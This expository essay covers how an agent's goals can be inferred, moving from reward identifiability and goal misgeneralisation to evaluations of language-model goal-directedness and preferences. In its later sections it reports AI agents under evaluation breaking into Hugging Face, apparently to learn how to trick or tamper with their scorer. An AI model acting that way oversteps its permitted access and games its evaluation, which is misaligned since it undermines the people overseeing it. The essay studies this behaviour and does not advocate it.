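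Looking inside the agent may help too. In another of their examples, Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds two particular cards, which is unlikely, but he is playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want money and think, given the odds, that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, given his confidence, that she will probably lose. Armstrong and Mindermann write a short program for each possibility. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. Someone who read Alice's program would know which goal she had, provided that the variables mean what their names suggest. Observers could also watch her play when she knows Bob's hand, since the two explanations of her call give her different beliefs as well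 as different goals.

### What remains ambiguous with a known planner

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which rewards would still fit unlimited evidence once we have settled on a planner.

A mouse can step from its nest into a doorway, and from there to some cheese, which ends the run. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward or penalty by 0.9. If the cheese is worth 10 to the mouse and nothing else matters, the route is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. A second mouse cares about the doorway instead. It gets 9 for entering and nothing for the cheese, with a penalty of 1 for each step it waits in the doorway and 10 for going back to the nest. The route is again worth 9. If somebody walls off the cheese, neither mouse gains anything by entering the doorway and staying there for ever.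 The first gets no reward, and the second's discounted penalties add up to exactly 9, cancelling its reward for entering.

We get the doorway reward from the cheese reward by *potential shaping*. We assign each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, in this case 10 for the doorway and 0 for the nest and the cheese. With a discount factor $\gamma$ (here 0.9), the new reward for a step from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$ is

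$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over a whole run, the additions cancel out except for the number assigned to the starting state, which the mouse can't change. Both rewards therefore have the same best policies in every environment, as long as the discount stays the same. The ambiguity in the doorway case doesn't affect predictions, because the mice would never behave differently. In the theorem on pseudo-terminal goals, by contrast, disconnecting the lever could show which mouse wanted cheese and which liked levers.

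Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number also leaves the best policies unchanged. If a perfectly rational mouse always takes the cheese over the crumb, we learn only that it values the cheese more. We can infer how much more from a mouse that makes mistakes, if we know how the frequency of mistakes depends on the reward they lose. Under the formula for $\pi_\beta$ with $\beta = 1$, a mouse that takes the cheese 88 per cent of the time values it at about 2 more than the crumb. Similarly, Skalse and colleagues show that when people judge which of two runs is better, an unlimited number of noisy answers determines the reward more closely than error-free answers do. They warn that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise.

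Even with this kind of noise, a policy in a single environment is compatible with many different rewards. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, explain this by counting. In a maze with 100 squares and four possible moves on each, specifying a reward for every move on every square takes 400 numbers. The probabilities of the four moves on each square add up to 1, so the policy provides only 300 independent numbers. The other 100, one for each square, could be anything.

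This ambiguity does no harm if every reward that fits leads to the same result in use. An engineer who wants a robot to run the same maze as well as the mouse can use any reward that has the same best policies as the mouse's. If the environment involves chance, even error-free comparisons may not be enough to find such a reward, because they provide only a ranking.

Using the reward in a different environment is riskier. Suppose a lever delivers cheese half the time and nothing otherwise, and a mouse presses it instead of taking a crumb worth 2. Pressing is worth 5 on average if cheese is worth 10 and an empty dispenser 0, but also if cheese is worth 0 and an empty dispenser 10, so either reward explains the choice. If someone repairs the lever so that it always delivers cheese, a mouse that likes cheese will keep pressing it, but a mouse that likes empty dispensers will take the crumb. Skalse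 and colleagues prove that if an action has different results in the new environment, a reward that fits the old behaviour can give that action any value. The proof relies on rewards that depend on an action's result as well as the action itself.

We would reject the idea that the mouse likes empty dispensers, but we would do so because of what we know about mice, not because of anything we saw this one do.

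### Goals that agree until something changes

The ambiguity is harder to notice when both goals are plausible. A mouse that runs to some yellow cheese may want that particular piece or any piece of cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard raise this problem of granularity. The mouse may also want only the protein in the cheese, an end to its hunger, or anything yellow.

Changing the environment can separate many of these goals, so one well-chosen test can be more informative than many runs in the original environment. Suppose we remove the yellow cheese from one corner of a maze, then put white cheese in a second corner and a yellow sponge in a third. A mouse that likes the original corner will still go there. A mouse that wants any cheese will go to the white cheese, and a mouse that wants anything yellow will go to the sponge. A mouse that wanted only the original piece of cheese has no reason to go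 to any of the three corners.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran tests like this on trained neural networks. In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gives a reward of 10, and nothing else gives any. The levels varied widely, but during training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Running to the right-hand end therefore earned the same reward as going for the coin. When the researchers then placed the coin at random, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level.

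The paper calls this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but pursues a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. It reports the same behaviour in three other tasks.

| Task | Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere | Ran to the right-hand end |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
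| Maze with a line | Yellow line | Red line and yellow gem | Went to the gem 89 per cent of the time |
| Keys and chests, with a reward only for opening chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

In the last task, the agent needed only half the keys. It sometimes spent the rest of the level trying to reach the keys displayed in the corner of the screen, which it already had.

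*CoinRun* (2023) reported that an agent trained on 100,000 levels of the coin game got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. An agent can also often pick up the coin on its way to somewhere else, so the success rate on its own is misleading.

A policy that fails in a new environment may have lost its abilities rather than changed its goal. To distinguish the two, Langosco and colleagues used Orseau and colleagues' method of comparing agents and devices. In a small grid, a policy that reliably went to where the goal used to be had a 99.99 per cent probability of being an agent, compared with about 7 per cent for a policy that got stuck when its starting position changed.

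It was still unclear whether the agent was trying to move right, because it might have been heading for the wall. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent went through it and kept going right all 114 times it reached it. But its critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave the highest values to positions just in front of the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no significant difference. The critic and the part that chose the moves had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin. Someone who looked only at the critic would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

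More varied training made the intended goal easier to learn. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins throughout the rightmost fifth of the level later went for coins anywhere in the level. In the maze, the agent improved as the researchers enlarged the region where the cheese could be, but it kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large.

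### How many tests are enough

Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh distinguish two kinds of ambiguity in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). *Representational* ambiguity is between rewards that would always lead to the same behaviour, such as a reward and its double. *Experimental* ambiguity is between rewards that would lead to different behaviour in some environment that nobody has tried yet.

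Experiments can reduce the second kind quickly. Suppose a mouse prefers nuts four steps away to cheese 11 or more steps away, but not to cheese any closer. With a discount of 0.9 per step, the nuts must be worth between 48 and 53 per cent as much as the cheese ($0.9^7$ to $0.9^6$). Amin and Singh show that if experimenters can build any environment they like, the number of experiments they need grows only with the logarithm of the precision they want. Cao and colleagues prove that, for agents that make the right kind of random mistakes, two sufficiently different environments are enough to determine the reward up to a constant. They assume that the reward depends only on the state and the action, which rules out the empty-dispenser problem.

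Both results assume a known planner and a fixed list of states, so they don't show that a few tests will identify any goal. If the list includes the mouse's position but not the colour of what it finds, no experiment described in those terms will show whether the mouse wants cheese or anything yellow.

No finite set of tests can separate all possible goals. A test with two possible results divides the candidate goals into at most two groups, so ten such tests divide them into at most $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ groups. The number of possible goals is unlimited, so some will always remain in the same group. For example, "get the coin" and "get the coin in the levels tested so far, and run to the right in all others" lead to the same behaviour in every past test.

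If one goal takes more bits to describe than another and predicts the evidence no better, we can usually reject it. Langosco and colleagues also expect agents to learn goals that are simpler than the intended one, or that provide rewards more often. But a goal that is simple for a network may not be simple in English. "Yellow things" and "diagonal lines" are about equally short, and few people could have predicted that the agent in the maze would go by colour rather than shape. The safest approach is therefore to test the differences that would matter most. If an agent will collect coins in levels where they could be anywhere, someone should test it with the coin moved before relying on the agent, but it may not matter whether the agent would also chase a silver coin.

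Experimenters have more freedom with language models than with mice. They can run the same model from the same starting point thousands of times and change one word of its input between runs. But no short list of states covers everything that might affect what the model does, and nobody knows exactly how it plans. If it fails to do what the user asked, it may be pursuing a different goal or may have reasoned badly, and these possibilities need different tests.

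## What tests of language-model agents show

Before testing whether a language-model agent has a goal, we have to decide what the agent is. It may be the trained network, which is only a file of numbers until someone runs it; the network together with the instructions and tools a developer gives it; a character the network plays; or a group of agents that share their work. The goal we should ascribe can depend on which we mean.

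### Which system has the goal

One network can produce the preferences of many different people. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had Meta's Llama 3.3 70B choose between American policies while standing in for more than 30 politicians and party averages. The preferences they inferred for each spread out from left to right much as one would expect. If the network has a goal here, it is to answer as the requested character would, so there is little point in asking whether the network itself wants to abolish the federal death penalty. An observer would miss this goal if she left the request out of her description, as she would with the robot that fetches whichever block someone asks for.

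The software around a model also affects its performance. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) tests models in conversations where they have to bargain over a price or ask for a donation. A Qwen model did better on all four main outcomes with an interface that joined reasoning, actions and observations in one continuing loop than with a control that only kept its earlier reasoning.

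A group can have a goal that explains what a single member does. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside inquiry into the July attack on Hugging Face, some agents risked their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the others. Such an agent seems to be pursuing its own task badly, but it is doing something useful for the group.

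The best unit to ascribe a goal to depends on what we want to predict. Someone who runs one product needs to know what the network will do with that product's instructions and tools, while someone about to release the network to thousands of developers needs to know what it will do in all their products. A goal belongs to the trained network, not just to one use of it, if it persists when the instructions, tools and character change. Most studies change only some of these, so their results are mainly about a network with a particular prompt.

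### Using abilities for an assigned goal

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues) measures how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue the goal in its prompt. In one task, the model must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block any number of times, but the readings are noisy.

The researchers first give the model nothing to do except estimate heights, and they record its errors. They then simulate a builder that makes the same errors and always picks the two blocks that seem tallest. This predicts how well the model would do if it used its measuring ability fully. Let $R$ be the height of the model's tower, $R_0$ the height of a tower of two random blocks, and $R_c$ the height that the simulated builder achieves. Then

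$$GD = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R] - \mathbb{E}[R_0]}{\mathbb{E}[R_c] - \mathbb{E}[R_0]}.$$

Suppose there are four blocks, with heights drawn uniformly at random between 5 and 10 cm. On average, a tower of two random blocks is 15 cm tall, and a tower of the two tallest is 17 cm. If the simulated builder averages 16.8 cm and the model averages 16.35 cm, they beat the random average by 1.8 cm and 1.35 cm, so the model scores $1.35/1.8 = 0.75$. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it measures as well as it can.

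In a second task, the model had to divide blocks of known height into two towers as close to equal in height as possible. In a third, it also had to build the towers, while the environment replaced a fifth of its actions with random ones and sometimes added an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. A fourth task combined all of this with measuring the blocks. In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

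Most of the models did not use their abilities fully. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but they seemed to fall slightly short on the two tasks that involved measuring. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and got readings of 10.17 and 10.29 cm for two of them, although a single reading of a 10 cm block is typically off by about 1 cm. It wrote that it should probably measure again, but started building instead.

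The score separates effort from skill. No model did the third task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high on it. GPT-4o scored lower because it did no better than other models on the whole task, even though it could carry out a given plan almost without error when it had nothing else to do. The models also ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. But the prompt makes a difference. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter.

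A low score shows that a model is not pursuing the assigned goal as hard as it could, but not that it has no goal. Developers often train models to keep their answers short, and a model that stops measuring early may be trying to do that instead. The score can also be too high if a model makes little effort even when measuring is its only task, because the prediction will then be too low and the model will seem to be doing its best.

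### Reading the maze from inside the model

Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, by observing its behaviour and examining its activations. They gave the model a complete text map of a grid and had it move to a goal square one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open floors to mazes. They define a system as goal-directed to the extent that its moves are the best ones for reaching the goal, given its own representation of the grid.

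The model made the optimal move every time on open grids and about two-thirds of the time in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was not just relying on a habit such as moving right. It also succeeded every time when it had to collect a key and open a door to reach the goal.

When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned from text about games that keys lead to progress. If so, the model's goal of reaching the square came from the prompt, but its attraction to keys came from training. When the grid offered two equally short paths, one with a key on it, the model succeeded in 71 per cent of runs, compared with 76 per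 cent without the key. That difference could easily be due to chance.

To find out how the model represented the grid, Arghal and colleagues trained a probe to identify the contents of each square from the model's activations. The probe was right about 70 per cent of the time, and even on the largest grids it placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average. About 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the grid decoded by the probe. The researchers conclude that many of the failures came from an inaccurate map and not from a lack of goal-directedness.

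This is plausible, but the figure needs a baseline. On a fairly open grid, two of the four moves usually lead closer to the goal, so an inaccurate map will often make a wrong move look right by chance. Overall, the real grid also predicted the model's moves slightly better than the decoded grid did (87 per cent compared with 83, averaged over the five sizes).

Another probe was used to test whether the model's activations encoded a plan. It predicted the next move correctly 42 per cent of the time from activations before the model had reasoned, and 66 per cent of the time from activations afterwards. The earlier activations were better for predicting the first five moves together, though the probe got all five right only 7 per cent of the time (random guessing would manage 0.1 per cent). The model may represent a rough route at first and then mainly the next step.

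A probe can find information that a network doesn't use, and that may be the case here. Arghal and colleagues altered the activations to match a grid in which the agent or the goal had moved. The model's choices changed only when they altered every layer at once, either where the prompt described the grid or just before the model gave its answer. Altering single layers at the kind of position where the probes had read the map had no effect. The decoded map is therefore good evidence of what information the model has encoded, but weaker evidence of what determines its choices.

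### Preferences between outcomes

The tower and the maze come with a goal in the prompt. Mazeika and colleagues wanted to know whether models have preferences that nobody assigned. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two they would prefer, allowing only the answer A or B. They then gave each outcome an average utility $m$ and a variance $v$, choosing the numbers that best fitted the answers. Under their formula, the chance that a model picks $x$ over $y$ is

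$$\Phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}},$$

which is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. If two outcomes have averages 1 apart and both variances are 1, the model should choose the better one about 76 per cent of the time.

The formula fitted the preferences of larger models better. If a model's preferences between pairs were random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. For the largest models, less than 1 per cent were circular. Larger models also tended to value a gamble at close to the average utility of its results. When asked an open question, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

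This finding seems to hold for newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, in four areas such as animals and countries. The utilities correctly predicted 94 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting, although the questions had the same form as those used to fit them.

When a model has to answer with a single token, the network gives each possible answer a score and converts the scores into probabilities with the same exponential formula as in $\pi_\beta$. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) treats these scores as utilities. Such utilities always exist for a single question, whatever the network does, so the test has to cover many questions. The informative result is that the models rarely had circular preferences when asked the questions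 separately. The paper distinguishes coherence from whether irrelevant features of a question change the answer. Mazeika and colleagues deal with one such feature, the order of the options, by asking each question in both orders and combining the answers. A model that always answered A would then be counted as indifferent between all the options.

Their most striking results are exchange rates. GPT-4o, they report, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Nobody got these rates by asking for them, and the model may deny such a preference if someone asks outright. The rates come from curves of the form

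$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X,$$

where $N$ is the number of lives or other goods of type $X$. If two types have the same $a$, the exchange rate between them is $e^{\Delta b / a}$, where $\Delta b$ is the gap between their curves. Because the gap is in the exponent, halving it would turn a rate of ten to one into about three to one. The order of the countries is therefore more trustworthy than the size of the rates.

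The answers may also depend on how the question is asked. The prompt required a single-letter answer, and a model that can reason first may answer differently. A reader commenting on Arctotherium's *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, which uses a similar method, reports that older versions of DeepSeek gave more conservative answers in Russian than in English. If that is right, some of the apparent ranking may belong to a character that the wording prompts the model to play, rather than to the network itself.

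*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which six models estimated how much a particular person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotels. No single utility function came close to fitting the estimates. This need not contradict the earlier finding, because the models were judging somebody else's preferences. The task was also harder, since they had to name consistent amounts rather than just pick the better of two options.

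A model could rank owning a parrot above owning a goldfish and never do anything to get a parrot, so a ranking alone is not a goal. Even the question about the painting only compares one stated answer with others. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* then uses the fitted rankings in behavioural experiments, and its subtitle reports a "utility-behavior gap". Yamin, Tang and colleagues, in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, start from decisions instead. They ask a model how likely it thinks various possibilities are, have it make a decision, and work out how bad each outcome would have to be for that decision to be reasonable. Asking for the probabilities separately helps with the problem in Alice's poker game, where the same call could serve opposite goals depending on her beliefs.

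### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, try to separate a model's consistent mistakes from its erratic ones by giving it the same task at least 30 times. They divide its average error into a part that comes from its typical answer being wrong (squared bias) and a part that comes from its answers differing between runs (variance). Their measure is

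$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}.$$

Suppose a coding agent has to pass one test and succeeds with probability $p$. Its squared bias is $(1-p)^2$ and its variance is $p(1-p)$, so its error-incoherence is $p$. An agent that always fails scores 0, and one that fails one time in ten scores 0.9. The second agent pursues the goal of passing the test much better than the first, despite its higher incoherence score, because the measure describes only an agent's failures.

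Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on coding and on questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the less consistent their errors were. This also held when the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question, so it can't be explained only by harder questions taking longer. Accuracy was about the same in the long and short attempts.

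Long reasoning may result from confusion rather than cause it. Allowing more reasoning slightly reduced inconsistency in every model except Sonnet 4. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In small networks trained to imitate an optimiser, increasing size reduced bias faster than variance, so the networks may have learned the objective before they learned to pursue it consistently.

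Combining attempts greatly reduced error-incoherence, because averaging the answers of $E$ runs divides the variance by $E$ and leaves the bias unchanged. For example, if a single run has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 3, its error-incoherence is 75 per cent, but an average of 32 runs has an error-incoherence of about 9 per cent. The group of runs is a far more consistent system than any single run. Hägele and colleagues note that this rarely works for agents acting in the world, because they usually can't undo an action and try again, but they expect other ways of correcting errors to have a similar effect.

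Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, they will probably fail in ways that serve no stable goal. The evidence only partly supports this. An agent may make the same mistake every time because it has a false belief rather than a wrong goal. A system can also pursue an unwanted goal by different means at different times, so inconsistent errors don't rule out such a goal. The researchers also chose tasks with a known right answer and, they believe, no serious mismatch between what developers intended and what training rewarded. They expect consistent errors to dominate where there is such a mismatch.

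### What the agents in the July attack were after

In the attack on Hugging Face, it mattered which of two goals was ascribed to the agents. The agents broke in while OpenAI was testing them on cybersecurity tasks. The Decoder initially described their aim as stealing solutions to the test. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, later concluded instead that they seemed mainly to want to understand how the automatic scorer worked.

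Either goal would have led to the break-in, so to tell which one the agents had, METR relied on messages they had sent one another and on about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and written reasoning. In a summary under the same title, Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds that the most common reason agents gave for joining was to learn about the scorer so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Others were looking for solutions to particular tasks or for shared resources. The attribution is therefore a claim about most of the agents, and it fits some better than others.

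These agents wrote their reasoning while they were deciding what to do, which makes it better evidence than an explanation given afterwards, though a model may still write a reason that did not drive its action. There was far too much of this reasoning for the investigators to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR calls often unreliable. One could test the conclusion by running similar agents in a sealed copy of the environment and telling half of them exactly how the scorer works. If METR is right, the agents told this should have much less interest in breaking in, but if they wanted the answers, they would still have a reason to break in.

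OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models' actions were misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. But the goal that METR's account suggests, getting a pass from the scorer, is close to the assigned one, since in most tests an agent gets a pass by doing the task. The two goals lead to different actions when there is another way to get a pass, just as going for the coin and running to the right led to different actions once the coin had moved.

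### Assigned goals, preferences and unassigned goals

These studies support three kinds of claim: that a system pursues the goal in its prompt, that it has stable preferences, and that it pursues a goal nobody gave it. None of them implies the others. A model could work as hard as it can at anything a user asks and have no lasting preferences of its own. Another model could rank 500 outcomes consistently and never act on the ranking. A group of agents could pursue a pass mark for several days without having a preference that would show up in another setting.

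Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models are more coherent, while Hägele and colleagues found that they sometimes aren't. This apparent disagreement is partly a difference in method. Mazeika and colleagues combine many answers to find a model's typical preference, which averages out much of the variation between runs that Hägele and colleagues set out to measure. A model can therefore have stable preferences on average and still act erratically on a single occasion. Sonnet 4, for example, gave a different response nearly every time Hägele and colleagues asked it a question about being disconnected. The variation matters as much as the average for predicting what a model will do in one long task.

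We also can't infer from the half-hearted tower building that current agents don't persist. The four main studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, whereas the July attack mainly involved a newer, unreleased OpenAI model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The preference method has since passed a test on newer models. Nobody seems to have done the same for the tower tasks or the division of errors, so we don't know whether those results hold for newer models.

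*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) takes 400 moments from partly completed tasks in simulated households, science laboratories and online shops. It compares what five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, do when they can see the task and when every statement of it is replaced with a row of x's. If an agent acts the same way in both cases, the task was probably not guiding that action. However, the earlier steps remain visible, and an agent might be able to infer the goal from them.

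*Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes Chiappetta and Mahari's graded test of goal stability. A system that can restate its goal but is easily diverted is graded lower than one that keeps to its goal throughout a single context. The test includes attempts to redirect the system, so it can distinguish an agent that keeps its goal despite distraction from one that has not yet been distracted.

*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) reads sub-goals from a model's internal state. The researchers also intervene on that state and have another model judge whether the text that follows fits the intended sub-goal. They would have to repeat the intervention with other instructions, tools and characters to find out whether the goal belongs to the network or only to the prompt.
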